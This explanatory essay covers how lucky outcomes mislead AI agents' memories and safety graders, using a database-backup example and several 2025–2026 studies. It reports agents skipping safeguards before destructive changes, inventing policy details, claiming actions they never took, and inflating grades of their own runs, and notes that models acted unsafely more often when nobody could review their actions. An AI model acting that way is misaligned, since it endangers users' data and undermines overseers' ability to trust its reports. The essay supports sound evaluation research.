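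A better instruction would separate the question of whether the past decision was good from the question of what to choose next time. Nakayashiki acknowledges that no result in the experiment reflected a real change in a tool's reliability, so the experiment can't show how much useful learning either remedy would prevent.

### Lucky successes without a record

The models had good reasons to ignore it when the worse tool succeeded by luck. The log showed that this tool failed in 30% to 50% of its runs, and it was no cheaper or faster than the better one. The scripted agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

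An agent that skips backups may have no record of how often changes corrupt data, but it can see that skipping saves 10 minutes. After 49 out of 50 runs, the lesson that this database doesn't need backups would fit everything the agent had just seen. Following ReasoningBank's instruction for successful runs, the model would then explain why the run went well, and it might credit the skipped backup for the quick finish. Lucky success should be most misleading in these conditions, which Nakayashiki did not test.

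Such lessons could also accumulate. An agent that always skips the backup would write lessons from 49 clean runs, on average, before its first corruption. If it then has 50 past runs equally similar to the next task, and the harness retrieves one, the agent has only a 1 in 50 chance of reading the warning.

In Ouyang and colleagues' shopping tests, the success rate fell from 49.7% when the agent retrieved one past run to 44.4% when it retrieved four. Having the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing lessons raised the rate to 53.0%. Comparing attempts could expose luck if a tool fails once in every six runs. But if all five attempts skip the backup, there is a 90% chance that none of them corrupts the data.

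The harness could keep a running count of the agent's changes and of how many corrupted the data, then show both numbers alongside any lesson about backups. The counts would take up less of the context than 50 lessons. In the experiment, the same kind of record probably kept lucky successes from misleading the models.

### How closely agents copy past runs

An agent that stores whole runs can also copy a bad decision without writing any advice. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, that answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent could copy the mistake, store the new run, and copy the mistake again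 later.

The researchers compared success rates under four rules for what to store.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that an automatic evaluator approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

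In the health records and driving cases, storing every run was worse than storing nothing new. Checking each run against the correct answer worked best in all three cases, but a run that reached the correct answer by luck would also pass that check.

Xiong and colleagues also judged memories by what happened after the agent used them. They deleted a memory once the agent had retrieved it several times and the resulting runs had a low average score. With accurate scores, deletion raised the success rate on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%. With the automatic evaluator's scores, it lowered the success rate at driving from 37.0% to 34.0%.

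Averaging a memory's score over several uses removes some luck, but probably not enough when disasters are rare. If an agent copies a run that skipped the backup, its next change still has a 98% chance of passing, so the memory would have a high average score unless the harness also counted the minutes lost and waited for many uses.

### Memories with inflated grades

Outside benchmarks, an agent usually has no correct answer to check against, so it may have to grade its own runs. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

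They then tested an agent on 1,534 questions that required it to write database queries. Before each question, the agent read four similar past cases with the grades it had given them. It had marked 90% of its right queries and 76% of its wrong ones as correct, and 42% of the queries it had marked as correct were wrong. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four cases was a wrong query marked as correct, and 61% when all four were. The pattern also appeared among easy, moderate and hard questions separately, which makes it less likely that hard questions simply caused both the misgraded cases and the new errors.

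A simple model shows how the errors build up. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong and $e$ the agent's error rate. The researchers estimated that

$$e = 0.32 + 0.38p$$

The memory stops getting worse when its share of wrong entries matches the share among newly trusted runs:

$$p = \frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e + 0.90\,(1-e)}$$

If bad memories had no effect on later errors, $e$ would stay at 0.32 and $p$ would be 28%. With the feedback, $p$ settles at 45%, close to the observed 42%.

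Having a stronger model, GPT-5.4, regrade Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers raised the correlation between grades and correctness only from 0.22 to 0.32, partly because GPT-5.4 tended to overrate the same wrong answers. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had found that ReasoningBank worked about equally well with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. But they simulated less accurate judges by flipping verdicts at random, so their result is weak evidence that ReasoningBank would work as well with a judge that keeps making the same mistakes as the agent.

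Asadolahi and colleagues propose a correction called LUCID, which lowers a memory's grade if it fails a check that doesn't require the correct answer. For database queries, LUCID looks for three warning signs:

- The query crashes, takes too long or gives different results when repeated.
- It returns nothing when the question calls for an answer.
- It searches for a name or other text that isn't in the question, which the agent may have copied from another case.

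About 90% of the memories that LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all memories. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory and slightly more, 54.0%, with self-graded memory, even though the grades were inflated. With LUCID, it answered 56.9% correctly. These accuracies are averages over two task orders, and LUCID's advantage over self-grading was 1.9 points in one and 3.9 points in the other.

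LUCID checks for wrong answers, so it would not flag a database change that went well without a backup. To lower the grade of the memory of that change, the harness would have to check whether the agent had made a backup first.

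## Grading an agent whose risky action did no harm

Developers and outside testers also judge runs when they test an agent's safety. If the agent skips the backup and the data survive, the result alone doesn't show that the agent took a risk. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that most agent benchmarks report only whether each run passed or failed, and that these scores influence which agents get funded, released and deployed. Developers can also use such grades as rewards in training.

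Suppose a company tests two agents on database changes. The first always makes a backup, but it runs out of time on 3% of changes and leaves the database untouched. The second never makes a backup and loses data on 2% of changes. Their pass rates are 97% and 98%, so the company deploys the second. Over the next 1,000 changes, people will spend about 60,000 minutes rebuilding lost data. The first agent would have spent 10,000 minutes on backups and left 30 changes to repeat. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar comparison between a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code, which both count as failures.

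### One run under three sets of instructions

Many safety evaluations use a language model as the grader, and its written instructions largely determine how much the outcome affects the score. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means almost no chance of harm. The grader must judge the likelihood and severity of harm from what the agent's actions led to, not from how risky such actions are in general. If a risky command fails with an error, the grader should usually treat harm as impossible. If the command succeeds, the grader must decide from the record whether harm was likely or only possible.

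*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It uses 596 agent runs to test whether a grader can spot dangerous mistakes that no attacker provoked. The grader has to judge what the agent did and claimed, "not what the environment returned". A run counts as unsafe if the agent skips a mandatory check before a destructive or irreversible action.

In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) search for ordinary-looking settings that lead a personal assistant agent to do something harmful. Their grader uses a scale from 1 (severely unsafe) to 5 (safe). Its instructions warn against outcome bias by name and add that a lucky outcome "does not redeem an unsafe process".

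Read literally, the three sets of instructions imply roughly these grades for the database agent:

| What happens | Tang and colleagues (0–3) | HINTBench | CONTRA (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up; the change corrupts the data; the agent restores them | 3 | Safe | 5 |
| Skips; the change fails with an error and alters nothing | 3 | Unsafe | 3 or 4 |
| Skips; the data survive | 1, or 3 if the grader takes the intact data as proof of safety | Unsafe | 3 or 4 |
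| Skips; the change corrupts the data; a colleague's copy rescues them | 1 or 2 | Unsafe | 2 |
| Skips; people spend 50 hours rebuilding the data | 0 or 1 | Unsafe | 2 |

The HINTBench column assumes that the grader treats a backup as a mandatory check. The agent makes the same decision in the last four rows, but only HINTBench grades it the same each time.

Under Tang and colleagues' instructions, an agent gets full marks for a reckless command that happens to fail. This grading is sensible for measuring damage, but it doesn't show what the agent would do with wider permissions. If a developer used these grades in training, the agent could learn to keep trying destructive commands that the test environment blocked. The colleague's copy may also improve the grade, because harm counts as less severe under the instructions if someone can undo it. The near miss could then score better than the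 run in which nothing went wrong.

CONTRA's instructions separate the process from the outcome, but its grading scale mixes them. Data loss is one sign of a 2 and irreversible harm is one sign of a 1, so bad luck lowers the grade. The scale handles near misses well, since a 2 also covers harm the agent avoided only through factors outside its control. Nöther and colleagues checked 200 of the grader's verdicts against human annotations and found it 98.5% accurate, but that check doesn't show whether luck affects the grades. A better test would use pairs of logs that are identical until the result appears.

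HINTBench's approach removes luck but can produce many false alarms, partly because graders have to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 24%. A verdict of safe or unsafe also can't show how much was at stake.

Even with these instructions, graders may rely on what happens later in a run. GPT-5.5 flagged 85.5% of the unsafe runs when it saw them in full, but only 45% when Wang and colleagues cut them off just after the first risky action. Later events may have revealed the danger, but many runs also contained more than one risky step, so the full versions gave the grader more mistakes to find.

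### Successes that break the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often runs that receive a passing grade contain a violation. It tested three models on τ-bench, in which an agent must follow a written policy while serving simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. Each model attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then checked the transcripts for six kinds of fault. Four concern the agent's conduct and honesty: breaking the policy, misstating it, misreporting data, and claiming to have done something it had not. The other two are ignoring what the customer wanted and leaving a question unanswered.

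| Model and task | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 did better than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks when only success counted, but worse when violations counted too. Counting violations also lowered reliability. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

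Most of these violations were not reckless actions. In the airline tasks, the agent's actions broke the policy in only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements, such as an invented flight detail or refund rule. Such statements can harm a customer, but making them is different from taking a needless risk. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally serious.

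The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the verdicts. They did not check the unflagged successes in the same way, so the true share of violations could be higher. GPT-5 was also grading its own runs, and checking only the flagged cases would not show whether it had graded them too leniently.

Some successes in the benchmark were lucky. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action and the run passed.

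Kirgis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Levy and others that found hidden violations in web browsing, where agents broke policies about when they needed the user's input.

### Hindsight in language-model judges

A grader that sees the result may also show hindsight bias. Researchers have found signs of it in language models, including when models judge clinical timelines. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested for it with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes.

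Each model first estimated how likely an outcome was without being told what had happened. In separate sessions, it was told that the outcome had occurred and estimated how likely it would have seemed beforehand. In some of these sessions, it was also told to set the outcome aside. The table shows how many percentage points these later estimates moved from the first.

| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | Not told to set it aside |
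|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

Without the instruction, three of the models raised their estimates by almost 50 points. A change that large suggests their estimates treated the event as having already happened, which may reflect a misinterpretation of the question. With the instruction, no model showed the usual hindsight effect, and most gave slightly lower estimates than before, perhaps from overcorrection. The situations come from a public dataset, so they may also have been in the models' training data.

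Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. This brought the estimates from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-reasoning version of Gemini closer to their original ones, but moved gpt-oss-120b's estimate about 6 points above its original.

The study did not ask models to grade agents, and a judge that recalls the risk correctly can still approve of a lucky decision. But it shows that one sentence in the instructions can make a large difference. It also shows that a grader's small errors can matter when harm is rare. A shift of 2 points hardly matters for most everyday events, but the whole risk of skipping the backup is 2 points. A judge that raised the chance of the data surviving from 98% to 100% would conclude that there had been no risk. So a grader, like a human reviewer, should receive the measured hazard rate if there is one.

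### The case for grading by results

Kirgis and colleagues argue against relying on outcome grades alone, but they grant that such grades are simple, easy to apply at scale and seemingly objective. Two testers who run a program to check whether the database works will get the same answer. Grading conduct requires a person or model to interpret a log, and either will make mistakes.

Rules can also forbid harmless acts. A company may require a backup before every change, even to a throwaway copy. An agent that skips that backup breaks the rule but saves 10 minutes at almost no risk. Written tests can be just as crude. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate solutions. A supporter of outcome grades could reasonably say that results at least show whether anyone was worse off.

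When harm is rare, a result is easy to check but gives the tester very little information. An agent that never makes a backup has a 13% chance of getting through 100 test changes without losing any data. The log of a single run shows whether it made one. Even a fairly poor grader of logs would give the tester more information in a few runs. If it misread one log in ten at random, it would flag the reckless agent in about nine runs out of ten and the careful agent in about one in ten. More runs would not correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, such as accepting an empty file as a backup, so someone still has to check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

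The objection about rules is a good reason to record rule-breaking and needless risk separately, since a single grade would hide which problem a company has. An agent that skips a required backup on a throwaway copy of a database breaks a rule but creates little risk. The rule-breaking is still worth recording, because the company may need to know whether its agents follow instructions whose purpose they can't see. Skipping a backup on a live database is reckless even if no rule requires one.

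### What a grader needs to know

A grader could score needless risk as the expected loss from the agent's action minus the expected loss from its best available option. On the live database, skipping the backup loses 60 minutes on average and making one takes 10, so an agent that skips it scores 50 minutes whether or not the data survive. On a throwaway copy that someone could replace in 5 minutes, skipping the backup loses 0.1 minutes on average, so it is the best option and scores 0.

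The grade should depend on the risk that the agent had reason to expect. To calculate that risk, the grader needs to know what information the agent had, including the hazard rate and any instructions about the database.

The grader also needs to know what the agent checked. Suppose one in ten databases that look like throwaway copies are live. An agent that skips the backup without looking loses about 6 minutes per change on average, which is less than a backup takes. But if a check takes only a few seconds, an agent that looks first and backs up only the live ones would lose little more than 1 minute. Failing to check therefore counts as a loss of about 5 minutes, even when the database turns out to be a copy.

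Finally, the grader needs the range of possible results and how far people could reverse each one. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, list six features of a situation that affect risk:

- how harmful the action's direct effect is
- how many people or things it affects
- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on them
- whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect
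- whether anyone can undo it afterwards

They changed one feature at a time in recorded runs. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the change replaces the video editor running on it with an intensive-care monitor.

The evaluation also prevents luck from affecting the grade. Shang and colleagues stop each run at a decision point and ask the model for its next thought and action, which a panel of language models grades before any result exists. In 1,249 such cases, the 20 tested models often failed to adjust when a safeguard disappeared. Once nobody could review the action before it took effect, models gave unsafe answers in 52.3% of the cases they had originally handled safely.

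Their design also penalises needless refusal. An agent that refused every database change would never lose data, but it would not be doing its job. Some cases have a safe way to do what the user asked, as the backup example does, while others have none. The leading commercial models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of the cases with a safe way and 27% to 40% of those without one.

The panel received a description of the danger in each case, which graders often lack. Without one, a grader may overlook a risk that it would recognise in the abstract. Tang and colleagues found that models released between mid-2023 and early 2025 recognised more than 98% of dangers in a short description of the situation and the action, but only 60% to 88% in the full record of the same run. Every case in both tests was dangerous, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the tests don't measure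 how many false alarms the short descriptions would cause. Still, the results suggest that a grader could first summarise the log as "the agent changed a live database without a backup" and then judge that sentence. The summary should leave out whether the data survived.
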